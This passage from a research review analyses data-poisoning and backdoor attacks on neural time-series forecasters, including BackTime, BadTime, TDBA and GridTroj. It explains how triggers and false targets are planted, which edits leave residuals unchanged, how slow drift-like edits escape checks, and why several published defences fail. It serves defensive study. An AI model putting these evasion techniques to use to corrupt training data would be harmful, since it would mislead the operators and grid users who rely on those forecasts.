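The paper is not entirely clear about whether the experiment altered any targets. The formulas add the changes to the inputs and keep the targets clean, but in the description of the set-up, the attacker adds them to the household's data, which would be a series edit. In either case, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of altering the targets alone.

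### Wireless traffic forecasts

Mobile networks forecast traffic at each base station to plan capacity, and poisoning research has often used these forecasts as a test case. Zheng and Li (2022) describe *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* as the first systematic study of training-stage attacks on these forecasters. It covers both centralized and distributed training.

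In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) used hourly call volumes from 100 base stations in Milan, with seven weeks for training and one for testing. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, to predict each hour's volume from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. They left the targets clean and altered the inputs by up to 30% of the traffic range, taking repeated small steps in whichever direction raised the error most.

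Although the paper is about poisoning, most of its figures come from altering the test inputs of a trained model. For example, changing every test input by up to 30% of the range raised the ordinary forecaster's mean squared error from 0.0173 to 0.1145. Altering test inputs is usually defined as evasion, so these figures don't measure the effect of false training data.

In the one comparison that concerns training, Ilbert and colleagues trained an LSTM entirely on altered inputs as a defence against such inputs. Its mean squared error on clean test data was 0.0509, 2.9 times the ordinary model's. The increase is a side effect of the defence, but it gives an idea of how large the error can get when every training input is false. The traffic's standard deviation averaged 0.26 after normalisation, so forecasting the average would give a squared error of around 0.07, not much worse than 0.0509.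 Ilbert and colleagues did not compare the result with random changes of the same size.

Other studies of these forecasters are less directly about training targets. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), the attacker adds fake base stations to a federated system. The fake stations have access only to the initial and current shared models, not the training data, so they corrupt the result through the model updates they send. The experiments, again on Milan data, show that the attack works, but they don't measure the effect of a false target.

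LSTM forecasters in general have had little testing of this kind, as Chen, Hung and colleagues (2024) note when they propose their own attack.

### Experiments that change only the targets

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, kept the inputs unchanged. They trained a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns, on daily Google share prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on later prices up to 2018. The network used 30 days of price changes to predict one of two labels, buy or sell, rather than a number. The labels were based on the price 14 days ahead.

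In one experiment, researchers reversed 10% of the training labels, choosing the windows on which a model trained on unaltered labels lost the most money in simulated trades. After retraining, the network's test loss rose from 2.65 to 5.8, and a simulated trading profit of $2,748 became a loss of $915. The share of correct predictions fell only slightly.

The doubled loss is weaker evidence than it looks. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave buying and selling a 50% chance every day would score 0.69, and the clean model scored 2.65, which is already much worse. Another clean model of the same design elsewhere in the study scored 4.95, and Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining from new random weights. The two clean models therefore differed by 2.3, compared with 3.15 between the clean and poisoned models. Because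 the study ran each model only once and didn't test random label flips, it's not possible to say how much of the increase came from the altered labels.

The stronger evidence on altered targets comes from outside forecasting. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) studied models that predict a number from independent records rather than a time series. They left existing examples unchanged and added new ones, whose inputs were genuine but whose targets were moved to the far end of the permitted range. The forecasting equivalent would be a supplier slipping extra windows into a prepared dataset, each with a real history followed by false future values. The attacker needed some similar data but no knowledge of the model.

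Their main example was predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous if the dose is too large or too small. They added 2% false records, about the share the average contributor had supplied to the real dataset. A neural network's mean absolute error rose 23%, from 10.05 to 12.33, and the median rise across seven types of model was 29%. The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about a fifth.

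Across 26 datasets, 4% false examples about doubled the mean squared error of most models, and the error grew roughly linearly with the share of false examples. The error of two models rose much less because they give large residuals less weight than ordinary least squares does. In the warfarin test, the error of one of them, Huber regression, rose by less than 1%. Most of the increase in the other models' error therefore depended on the false targets being extreme.

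Müller and colleagues tested an older attack that places false examples at the extreme corners of the input range, but they didn't test random changes of the same size. With 10% false examples, the older attack raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Real records rarely fall in those corners, so the network could fit the false examples without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. This agrees with the kernel calculation, in which a false target has little effect on forecasts for inputs unlike its own. A forecaster's overlapping windows let an attacker avoid this limitation by attaching a false target to a common pattern, where it conflicts with the targets of many genuine windows that look almost the same.

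### Comparing the measurements with the linear calculation

The increases in error that Müller and colleagues measured are well below the least-squares limit for target-only edits, which is the mean square of the edits. Their data run from 0 to 1, and each false target differs from the true one by between 0.5 and 1. With 4% false examples, the limit is between about 0.01 and 0.04. Most models had a clean squared error of around 0.003, so doubling it added around 0.003, between about a twelfth and a third of the limit.

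Müller and colleagues found that error rose by around 50% with 2% false examples and 100% with 4%, so the added error grew roughly in proportion to the share of false examples. In a linear model, doubling that share roughly doubles the shift in the coefficients, which should increase the added squared error about fourfold. One likely reason for the slower growth is that they retuned each model on the poisoned data, and tuning can lead to a stronger penalty when there are more false examples. Their attack also uses the most extreme targets first, so each further example has a little less effect.

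The Sievers results need a different calculation because the inputs changed. Random changes to targets mostly cancel out over many windows, but random changes to inputs don't. They make the inputs less informative, so the model relies on them less. With a single input of variance v and added noise of variance s², least squares shrinks the coefficient to

fitted coefficient = true coefficient × v / (v + s²)

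With enough noise, the altering household's coefficient approaches zero, and averaging it with an honest partner's gives about half the true value. In the AR(1) example, this raises the root mean squared error by at most 20% when the true coefficient is 0.8, and by at most 123% when it is 0.97. The random changes in the energy experiment raised error by 4% to 41%, which is within the range these figures suggest. The calculation also gives a reason why error rose most for solar forecasts: when a model stops relying on recent values, its error rises more if the series is more predictable. Sievers and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that solar output follows a more regular pattern than electricity use.

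Generated changes can do more damage because they need not average to zero. If the generator raised every input by the same amount, the altering household's model would learn to subtract that amount, and the averaged model would then forecast too low for everyone with clean inputs. Even a simple attack could do this, though it is unknown whether the generators in the experiment did.

The effect of having more honest participants also comes out roughly as the linear model predicts. If the server averages linear models, the shift in the coefficients is proportional to the attacker's share, and the added squared error to the square of that share. Going from one attacker in two households to one in five should then leave 16% of the added squared error. Converting the six poisoning results at γ = 0.9 to squared errors gives anything from 2% to 42%, with a median of 20%. (This is only approximate,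 because the clean error for comparison comes from pairs in both cases.)

So the linear calculation gives about the right size for these effects, even though the models are neural networks. It would be a mistake to apply the 131% figure to altered targets, because it depends on very large changes to half the data, and probably to the inputs alone. An auditor would most like to know how much slightly altered targets raise the error of a neural network that forecasts numbers from a time series, but none of the four experiments with detailed results measures this. The networks were also small, and Sievers and colleagues list LSTMs and transformers among the designs they have yet to test.

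An experiment to measure the damage from altered training targets would leave the inputs unchanged and measure the size of the edits relative to the clean residuals. It would also need random edits of the same mean square for comparison, and enough training runs to show how much test error varies by chance.

### Evidence from real incidents

In all four detailed studies, the researchers altered their own copies of existing datasets. None of the studies documents a deliberate change to the targets of a forecaster in use. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has already occurred in real-life settings, but the two works they cite are research papers on attacks against malware detectors and neural-network classifiers, not forecasters.

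This is thin evidence about how often such tampering happens, since a company with no clean model for comparison might never notice it.

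## Altered targets that plant a chosen forecast

The backdoors that Sievers and colleagues studied in household-energy forecasting raised error but did not produce a chosen forecast. To plant one, the attacker picks a shape, such as a hump in demand, and writes it over some stretches of the training record. The attacker also inserts a trigger just before each of those stretches, so the model learns that the shape follows the trigger.

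### What the training data look like

This example has ten hourly readings, cut into windows with four inputs and three targets. The attacker leaves the first four readings unchanged and uses the fourth, 20, as the base level. The trigger (in italics) is 1 above the base level and then 1 below it, which gives 21 and 19. The planted shape (in bold) is 2, 4 and 2 above the base level, which gives 22, 24 and 22.

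| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 20, 21, 19, 20, 22, 21, 19, 20, 21, 20 | 20, 21, 19, 20, *21, 19*, **22, 24, 22**, 20 |
| Window 1 | 20, 21, 19, 20 → 22, 21, 19 | 20, 21, 19, 20 → *21, 19*, **22** |
| Window 2 | 21, 19, 20, 22 → 21, 19, 20 | 21, 19, 20, *21* → *19*, **22, 24** |
| Window 3 | 19, 20, 22, 21 → 19, 20, 21 | 19, 20, *21, 19* → **22, 24, 22** |
| Window 4 | 20, 22, 21, 19 → 20, 21, 20 | 20, *21, 19*, **22** → **24, 22**, 20 |

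Only window 3 pairs the whole trigger with the whole shape. Comparing overlapping windows does not expose the change, because it is a series edit. Where the readings are around 35, the same edit would produce 36, 34 and then 37, 39, 37. No particular value recurs, so a defender has to look for a shape that repeats relative to the level just before it.

Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean error is the average gap between forecast and outcome on unaltered inputs. Planted-forecast error is the average gap between the forecast and the planted shape when the input contains the trigger, so a low value means the attack succeeded. Both are mean absolute errors unless stated otherwise. An unattacked model also has some planted-forecast error, so the attack's effect is only the reduction from that baseline.

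### BackTime

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting, in which one model forecasts several related series. They tested it on three California road-traffic datasets (PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08), a weather dataset and an electrical transformer dataset (ETTm1). The three neural forecasters they attacked, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer, each used 12 past steps to predict the next 12.

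The attack poisons 3% of time points in 30% of the series. The 3% counts only starting points, and each one brings a four-step trigger and a seven-step shape. If these stretches never overlapped, a third of the time steps in the attacked series would be false, or about a tenth of all values in the dataset. If they were also evenly spaced, every 24-step window in those series would contain at least one false value. The real share of false values is probably lower, because the attack picks the points that an unattacked model forecasts worst, and those tend to cluster.

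The trigger stays within 0.2 standard deviations of the last untouched value, and the shape within 0.4, but the original readings they replace may be further from that value. If traffic was climbing steeply, replacing the climb with a small hump could change some readings by much more than 0.4 standard deviations.

The table gives averages over the three models. In the random-trigger column, the attacker used one fixed random pattern as the trigger and chose the time points at random.

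| Dataset | Clean error, unattacked | Clean error, BackTime | Planted-forecast error, unattacked | Planted-forecast error, random trigger | Planted-forecast error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
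| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

BackTime cut error against the planted forecast by 44% to 84%. On the three traffic datasets, the models reproduced the planted shape about as accurately as they forecast real traffic.

Clean error rose by 6% at most and fell on three of the five datasets. On the weather data, the poisoned models' error was a third lower than the unattacked models', though probably not because of the poisoning. Most of that gap comes from TimesNet, whose error was unusually high without the attack (17.95, against 8.38 when poisoned), so small differences in this table deserve little weight.

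Lin and colleagues also claim that BackTime beat every rival attack on PEMS04 with every model, but their full results contradict this. With FEDformer, the random trigger had a planted-forecast error of 16.67, lower than BackTime's 25.92, even though BackTime had used FEDformer to design its triggers.

### Longer forecasts

In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted shapes in forecasts of up to 720 steps, a much longer horizon than the twelve steps above. They assume a more powerful attacker, a contractor who trains the model for the victim and can therefore change the training procedure as well as the data. By default, the contractor alters 10% of the windows. In each one, the contractor writes 28 trigger values across two series and replaces the first 55% of one series' targets with the shape.

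Xiang and colleagues tested six models on seven datasets at a horizon of 96. Error against the planted forecast averaged 0.72 for unattacked models, 0.67 for models attacked with BackTime and 0.29 for models attacked with BadTime. These errors are on a different scale from those of Lin and colleagues, and they cover the whole horizon, including the 45% where the attacker left the true values in place. BadTime raised clean error by only 0.7% on average. It still worked with 1% of the windows altered.

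The longer horizons rest on single runs of one model, TimesNet, on the transformer dataset ETTh1:

| Horizon | Clean error, unattacked | Clean error, BadTime | Planted-forecast error, unattacked | Planted-forecast error, BackTime | Planted-forecast error, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
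| 720 | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At 720 steps, BadTime's error on the planted forecast is roughly the same as its error on clean data. BackTime barely works at any of these lengths, though its attacker has less control over training.

The choice of which windows to poison matters to anyone searching for altered targets. BadTime poisons some windows whose true targets already resemble the shape and others whose true targets are very different from it. Xiang and colleagues explain that if every poisoned window resembles the shape, the model can learn to predict the shape from the ordinary inputs and ignore the trigger. In the windows with very different targets, the ordinary inputs predict a different outcome, so the model has to rely on the trigger.

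They report that the mix beats either kind alone, but their figures show a clear advantage only over similar windows. Over three runs, planted-forecast error was 0.300 with an even mix, 0.372 with only similar windows, and 0.333 with only dissimilar windows. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.03, so the gap between the mix and dissimilar windows could be chance. Choosing windows at random did worst, at 0.408. With the mix, a defender will face some altered targets that hardly differ from the originals and others that are inconsistent with the surrounding data.

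### Shapes that arrive later

In BackTime and BadTime, the planted shape starts at the first forecast step. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TDBA that puts a delay between the trigger and the shape. The trigger encodes where in the forecast the shape should begin, and each series can have its own delay. The false targets therefore need not sit next to the trigger in the record, so a search for suspicious neighbouring stretches could miss them.

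Liu and colleagues kept BackTime's models, its 12-step horizon and its rates of 3% of time points and 30% of series. They tested two versions of TDBA that generate the trigger differently, and measured planted-forecast error only where the shape should appear. The better version's error was 11% to 85% lower than BackTime's, depending on the dataset. On PEMS03, its planted-forecast error was 17.2, compared with 22.0 for BackTime, and its clean error was 18.3, compared with 17.5.

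BackTime had a handicap in this comparison, because each of its models learned a single fixed delay and then faced random ones. The results also include no unattacked model, so they don't show how much TDBA raised clean error. Lin and colleagues' unattacked models offer a rough comparison. They averaged 17.3 on PEMS03, close to TDBA's 17.5 and 18.3, and 24.3 on PEMS04, where both TDBA versions scored around 22. (One TDBA version has the same clean error, 18.32, on PEMS03 and PEMS08, and a second column repeats too, so the PEMS08 entry is probably a copying mistake.)

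The delays were also short. A seven-step shape in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, or 25 minutes in the traffic data. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with an attack on a city's rush hour that needs delays of one hour on some roads and two and a half hours on others.

### Harm downstream of the forecast

A forecast can match the planted shape closely and still do little damage. In *Mind the Intention* (June 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues measured the damage by feeding forecasts of solar and wind output into software that plans the operation of an electricity distribution network, and then applying each plan to the actual output. Their attack, GridTroj, sets the timing and shape of the false forecast based on how much they would raise the network's costs.

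The main model was PatchTST, a transformer, which forecast a day ahead in 15-minute steps. The attacker altered up to three of seven series, but Chen and colleagues don't give the share of windows altered. Clean error rose by 4% to 6% on three of the four test networks, and by 16% on the smallest, from 0.044 to 0.051. The mean squared planted-forecast error was 0.043, close to the poisoned models' average clean squared error of 0.040.

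The table shows how much worse each plan performed than the best plan possible with perfect forecasts, averaged over the four networks. Performance is measured by operating cost for dispatch, and by power losses plus penalties for voltage control.

| Planning task | Unattacked | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 46% | 60% | 87% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13% | 15% | 19% |
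| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17% | 20% | 28% |

In one worked case, the false forecast overstated solar output. The plan based on it left batteries undercharged, so the network bought power at peak prices and cut back car charging in the evening. If the operator had been unable to restrict charging in real time, the planning software would have found no workable plan.

GridTroj did more damage per unit of forecast error than the other two attacks. Someone auditing a forecaster's training data could therefore work out at which hours errors would do the most damage and check the targets at those hours first.

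### How much the altered targets contribute

A backdoor needs both false targets and a trigger. Lin and colleagues' experiments with random triggers give some idea of how much the trigger's design matters. A random trigger achieved between 31% and 90% of BackTime's reduction in planted-forecast error, with a median of 81%. On most datasets, consistently pairing the false targets with some fixed pattern was therefore enough to achieve most of the reduction. The exception was PEMS08, at 31%.

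In BadTime's tests on ETTh1 with TimesNet, a fixed random trigger achieved 55% of the full attack's reduction but raised clean error by 19%, from 0.424 to 0.504. A designed trigger therefore helps keep the test score normal. The attack also depends on the contractor's control over training. With an ordinary training objective, it achieved only 47% of the full reduction, which suggests that it would be considerably weaker if a supplier could alter only the data.

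TDBA's ablations concern only how the attacker designs the trigger. Removing information about the shape's position raised planted-forecast error on PEMS03 with Autoformer from 16.9 to 30.6 for one version and from 18.3 to 35.3 for the other. Both ablated versions did worse than a random trigger, which scored 25.8 on the same task, so they may have trained badly.

GridTroj has the most direct test of the targets. Chen and colleagues replaced its method of choosing what to poison with BackTime's, which knows nothing about the network. In the task with car charging, the shortfall dropped from 28% to 18%. Removing GridTroj's own trigger and training methods instead lowered it only to 23%, and the other two tasks followed the same order. The choice of false targets therefore did more for the damage than the machinery that planted them. (The replaced method also covers where the trigger goes,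 so the split is not perfectly clean.)

All of these ablations include a trigger, so they don't isolate the effect of the false targets. The reductions may also be somewhat overstated, because BackTime's trigger overwrites the latest readings with values near the level of the planted shape, and that alone might pull an unattacked model's forecast toward the shape. Lin and colleagues gave their unattacked models only clean inputs in the main comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't be large everywhere, because TimesNet on PEMS03 showed no reduction with a random trigger (28.6 unattacked, 29.3 attacked).

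### Why a good test score proves little

An attacker will normally choose a trigger that rarely occurs in the test set. If one test window in a thousand contained the trigger, and the error in that window were three times the usual, test error would rise by 0.2%. The 6% rise on PEMS03 is much larger, but a score of 18.23 looks suspicious only when compared with the clean model's 17.27.

You can't tell from the test score whether a repair has worked, either. Xiang and colleagues pruned their backdoored models and retrained them on clean data. This removed between 12% and 98% of the backdoor, depending on the dataset and the amount of clean data, but clean error always stayed within 0.05 of the unattacked model's. This is why some defences don't rely on the test score. TimeGuard works during training, and trigger reconstruction searches a finished model for the hidden pattern.

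The problem is worse if the test data come from the same supplier. If a buyer splits a tampered record into training and test portions, both will contain planted shapes. The backdoored model has learned to forecast those shapes well and a clean model would miss them, so the backdoored model could score better on that test set.

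## Why ordinary checks miss altered targets in dependent data

A defender who can't rely on the test score can check the training data and how well the model fits them. Common checks look for unusually large residuals or for targets that are inconsistent with those of similar examples. Some false targets escape these checks in any regression. Dependence between observations weakens the checks further, though it also makes some edits harder to hide.

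### Edits that leave no trace in the residuals

The AR(1) edit adds 0.06x_t to every target, where x_t is the previous value, and raises the fitted coefficient from 0.8 to 0.86. The new residual is

(y_t + 0.06x_t) − 0.86x_t = y_t − 0.8x_t

This edit leaves the residual in every row unchanged, so the residuals' average size, largest value and autocorrelation (correlation with their own earlier values) also stay the same. No test that uses only the residuals can detect the edit, however long the record is.

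The same holds for any number of coefficients. Least squares multiplies the targets by P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ to get the fitted values, which leaves residuals of (I − P)y. If the edit is a linear combination of the inputs, δ = Xc, then Pδ = δ, so the edit adds (I − P)δ = 0 to the residuals. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rows or how they relate to each other, so it also applies to independent medical records.

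For edits of other shapes, the squared size divides exactly into two parts:

‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The part of the edit that the model learns, Pδ, changes its fitted values, and the rest, (I − P)δ, ends up in the residuals. For an edit of a given size, a defender therefore sees less of it in the residuals when the model learns more of it. Even an edit that ends up entirely in the residuals may be hard to notice. For example, random changes of 0.1 to the targets raise the residuals' standard deviation from 1 to only about 1.005.

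Neural networks make altered targets harder to detect because they can fit more patterns. In the kernel approximation, the fitted values absorb most of any edit that varies smoothly with the inputs, so little of it shows in the residuals.

The AR(1) edit does leave a trace elsewhere, because it changes only the targets, so overlapping windows contain different values for the same reading. Editing the series itself avoids this mismatch.

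### Overlap can leave no clean windows

In a set of 9,809 independent records, 52 false values spoil at most 52 records and leave 9,757 for comparison. The 10,000-hour record with 96 inputs and 96 targets per window yields the same number of examples, but there the damage depends on where the false readings are:

| Position of the 52 false readings | Windows containing at least one |
|---|---|
| In one unbroken run | 243 (2.5%) |
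| Scattered at random | About 63% |
| Spaced 192 hours apart | All 9,809 |

Many defences try to separate clean examples from suspect ones and train only on the clean ones. With evenly spaced edits, every window is affected, so discarding the affected windows would leave no training data. Shorter windows reduce the problem. With 12 input readings and 12 output readings per window, the same 52 false readings affect at most 1,248 of 9,977 windows, or about one in eight.

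An edit that reaches every window may do little damage. If each of the 52 altered readings were off by one standard deviation, the mean squared change across the record would be only 0.005 of the series' variance. But the defender would have no clean windows left for comparison.

### Neighbouring windows repeat the false value

Comparing similar examples can expose a false price in a set of independent house sales, because similar houses sold at their true prices. In a time series, a window's most similar neighbours are usually the windows cut an hour earlier and an hour later, which each share 191 of its 192 readings. If reading 5,000 is false, 96 consecutive windows have it as a target, so comparing them with one another can make the false reading look correct.

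That agreement is one number copied 96 times. To get separate evidence, the defender has to compare windows that share no readings, and the 10,000-hour record contains at most 52 of those. Even windows that start a week (168 hours) apart share 24 readings.

### Correlated errors carry less information

An attacker who wants forecasts to be too high shifts their average error, so a defender might test whether that average differs from zero. With n independent errors of standard deviation σ, the average has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of σ/√n. If the errors instead follow an AR(1) process with autocorrelation φ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of about

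(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

For φ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so 1,000 such errors estimate an average about as precisely as 111 independent ones. The smallest shift the defender can reliably detect is three times as large as with 1,000 independent errors. To detect a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation at two standard errors, the defender would need 400 hourly errors (17 days of data) if they were independent, but needs 3,600 (five months) when they are correlated this strongly.

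A test that ignores the correlation would raise false alarms about half the time instead of the intended 5%, because the standard deviation of the average is three times what the test assumes.

Correlated errors don't show that a model is wrong. A correct one-step model has independent errors, because each error is just the new noise. A correct two-step forecast in the AR(1) example has an error of

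e_{t+2} + 0.8e_{t+1}

where e is the noise. The forecast made an hour later has an error of e_{t+3} + 0.8e_{t+2}. Both contain e_{t+2}, so an unexpected rise in that hour affects both. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) gives the general result for the best linear forecasts of a stationary series, one whose average and correlations stay fixed over time. Errors of h-step forecasts are at most a moving average of order h − 1, which means that two errors can be correlated only if they are fewer than h steps apart.

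In the AR(1) example, 1,000 five-step errors estimate the average error about as precisely as 219 independent errors would. At long horizons this equivalent number approaches 111, because the forecast settles at the series' mean and the error becomes the series' deviation from that mean.

Correlated errors also make the measured mean squared error less reliable. With 1,000 test points and normal noise, its chance variation is about 4.5% if the errors are independent, but 7.7% for five-step forecasts, whose errors are correlated. The AR(1) edit raises the five-step error by only 2.3%, which is smaller than this chance variation.

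Dependence does not make every estimate less precise. The coefficient fitted to 1,000 AR(1) values, for example, has a standard error of about 0.019, the same as it would have with independent inputs of equal variance. Dependence weakens the defender's tests most when they concern an average level and least when they concern a one-step relationship.

### Genuine drift gives slow edits cover

Real series also change without tampering, for example when households buy electric cars or sensors age. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times from the same industrial testbed. The system had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. They also mention boiler operators who retrain a model that predicts mass flow because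 the way they feed the boiler varies.

Retraining lets a model follow genuine drift, but it also fits the model to false readings that change slowly. Suppose the AR(1) series is hourly, and an attacker raises every reading by 0.1 in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and so on. The averages of two consecutive months typically differ by about 0.26 by chance, so a month-to-month comparison would miss each step. By the twelfth month the readings are 1.2 too high, and a model refitted every month has adapted to each step as if it were genuine drift.

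Comparing the twelfth month with the last unaltered month would reveal the change, since 1.2 is more than four times the usual difference due to chance. But a genuine rise of 1.2 would look the same. To tell the two apart, the defender needs evidence from outside the series, such as readings from a second meter.

Drift can also hinder the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues point out that if poisoning takes too long, normal changes in the system can undo its effect before the attacker exploits it.

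### A test of thirteen existing defences

Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen backdoor defences from classification to forecasting to see how they cope with these conditions. Ten act before, during or after training, and three inspect each input once the model is in use. They tested the defences on road traffic (PEMS03), weather and electricity transformer (ETTm1) data, using the neural forecasters SimpleTM, FEDformer and TimesNet. The attacks included BackTime and a fixed random trigger, with BackTime's usual horizon and poisoning rates.

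A successful defence raises planted-forecast error while keeping clean error low. The table groups the ten training defences by approach and gives their results on PEMS03, averaged over the three models. The clean errors are for BackTime.

| Defences | Approach | Clean error | Planted-forecast error, BackTime | Planted-forecast error, random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
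| Spectral, TED, TED++ | Remove windows that look unusual inside the network | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 | 18.4–20.1 |
| ABL, ESTI | Separate windows by training loss | 18.8–19.2 | 14.5–15.9 | 17.2–19.1 |
| IMS | Reconstruct the trigger and remove its effect | 18.4 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD | Repair the trained model with trusted data | 18.6–18.9 | 18.2–19.7 | 26.8–31.6 |
| PDB | Train in a protective backdoor that overrides the attacker's | 19.0 | 22.4 | 54.7 |

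The first six defences barely changed the backdoor. The other four weakened it, and PDB did best, though it raised clean error by 8% under BackTime. All four need a set of windows known to be clean, which takes a lot of work to assemble. TED, TED++, IMS and ESTI also need trusted data and still failed, so having it isn't enough.

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two errors into one score:

score = ½ × [1 + (1 − P₀/P) − (1 − C₀/C)]

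P and C are the planted-forecast error and clean error with the defence, and P₀ and C₀ are the same errors without it. A negative inner bracket counts as zero, so a useless defence scores 0.5. PDB averaged 0.67 over the two attacks, while the six defences that failed averaged between 0.49 and 0.52.

The planted-forecast error keeps rising as the forecast moves away from the planted shape, even if the forecast gets no closer to the true values. Lin and colleagues' unattacked models had an error of about 36 on PEMS03, compared with 54.7 for PDB against the random trigger. The sets of models differ slightly, but the gap is so large that PDB's forecasts for triggered inputs may well be wrong in some other way.

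The three checks that inspect inputs did little better than guessing. The best, TeCo, had an average AUC of 0.55. AUC is the chance that a check rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The checks also slowed forecasting, raising the time for 200 forecasts from about 2 seconds to between 10 and 278 seconds.

Some AUCs were well below 0.5. Against the random trigger on weather data, STRIP had an AUC of 0.30 and IBD-PSC 0.32. The triggered inputs did differ from clean ones, but in the opposite direction to what these checks assume. Reversing the ratings would give AUCs of 0.70 and 0.68, better than any TeCo achieved. However, a defender without known examples of the attack couldn't tell that the ratings needed reversing, and the reversed ratings would be less useful against BackTime.

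### Why the defences failed

Nguyen and colleagues say that ordinary checks miss altered targets partly because the signal is diluted across channels, the separate series that a model forecasts together. An attack on 30% of the series in PEMS03 affects about 107 of 358 road sensors, so a defence that judges whole windows is judging mostly normal readings. Poisoned windows were unusually similar to one another in the attacked series but not in the others. Their own defence, TimeGuard, also failed when they made it judge whole windows.

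The dilution depends on the series moving together. Suppose a check averages a suspicion score over many series, and the attack raises the score in 30% of them. Averaging cuts the attack's signal to 30% of its size. If every pair of series has a correlation of 0.5, the chance variation falls only to about 71%, so the attack is less than half as clear as in a single attacked series. With 358 independent series, the chance variation would fall to about 5%, and averaging would make the attack easier to see. (Real defences use more complicated scores, so this is only an illustration.)

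Ordinary checks may also miss altered targets because training loss stops separating poisoned windows from clean ones. Defences such as ABL rely on classifiers learning poisoned examples unusually quickly. With FEDformer on the weather data, however, the losses on poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because forecasting has continuous targets instead of a single false label, and because some overlapping windows contain only part of the attack.

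Those partial windows are common. One stretch planted by BackTime, made up of a trigger and the shape that follows it, overlaps 34 windows, but only one has the whole trigger in its inputs and the whole shape in its targets. The other 33 contain false values without the complete pattern. Some of these are hard to fit, so loss separates altered windows from clean ones less clearly.

These explanations are plausible, but the test can't show how much of the failure comes from dependence, because moving from classification to forecasting changed several things at once. Spectral and TED, for instance, compare examples within a class. Forecasting has no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues had to cluster the windows instead, and poor clusters may partly explain why these defences failed. Running the same defences on a regression task with independent records would help separate the causes.

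### How dependence constrains an attacker

Dependence also helps a defender detect an altered reading, because the readings around it help predict its true value. In the AR(1) series, readings have a standard deviation of 1.67 around the mean. When the defender predicts a reading from the ones on either side, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.78. Changing a single reading by 3 therefore shifts it by 3.8 standard deviations from its predicted value, compared with 1.8 from the mean.

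An attacker who wants to avoid such inconsistencies has to change more of the record. The target-only edit raised the fitted coefficient from 0.8 to 0.86 with a typical change of 0.1. To get the same coefficient in a consistent series, with the noise in each row unchanged, the change d_t to each reading has to follow

d_t = 0.86d_{t−1} + 0.06y_{t−1}

because every altered reading becomes the next input. The typical change grows to 0.46, more than four times as large, and the series' standard deviation rises from 1.67 to 1.96. The residuals still look normal, but a defender with an older copy of the record, or a second sensor, has a much better chance of noticing.

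In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested how well such constraints protect a model that its operators retrain on incoming data. The model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error triggered an alert. Only readings that didn't trigger one entered the next round of training, so an attacker had to change the model gradually.

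The data came from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. It recorded 51 signals every second, over seven normal days and four days that included 36 attacks. In ten of the attacks studied, the attacker falsified a sensor reading, for example by reporting a tank as nearly empty so that it would overflow. The poisoner knew everything about the detector and tried to make it accept each attack without triggering alerts on the poisoned data or false alarms on normal data.

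Kravchik and Shabtai found that poisoning failed for all ten attacks at full size. When they reduced the attacks' size, four succeeded. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of those four. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alert threshold of 0.2, and it failed when they lowered the threshold to 0.1.

They attribute much of this resistance to the physical links between signals. A false water level has to agree with the flow into the tank and with earlier water levels. They also suggest the network's small size helped, because it had too few parameters to fit an attack without getting worse on normal data.

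### Why a later study found the opposite

A year later, Kravchik and colleagues mostly succeeded in poisoning the same kind of detector with the same two methods. They tried seven of the ten attacks with windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 steps, for a total of 28 combinations. A simple method that moves the readings step by step toward the attack succeeded in 25 of them, and one that calculates each change by working backwards through the training succeeded in 20. The successful attempts needed 1 to 39 poisoned sequences.

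| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, recorded at the plant | Seven, simulated on normal recordings |
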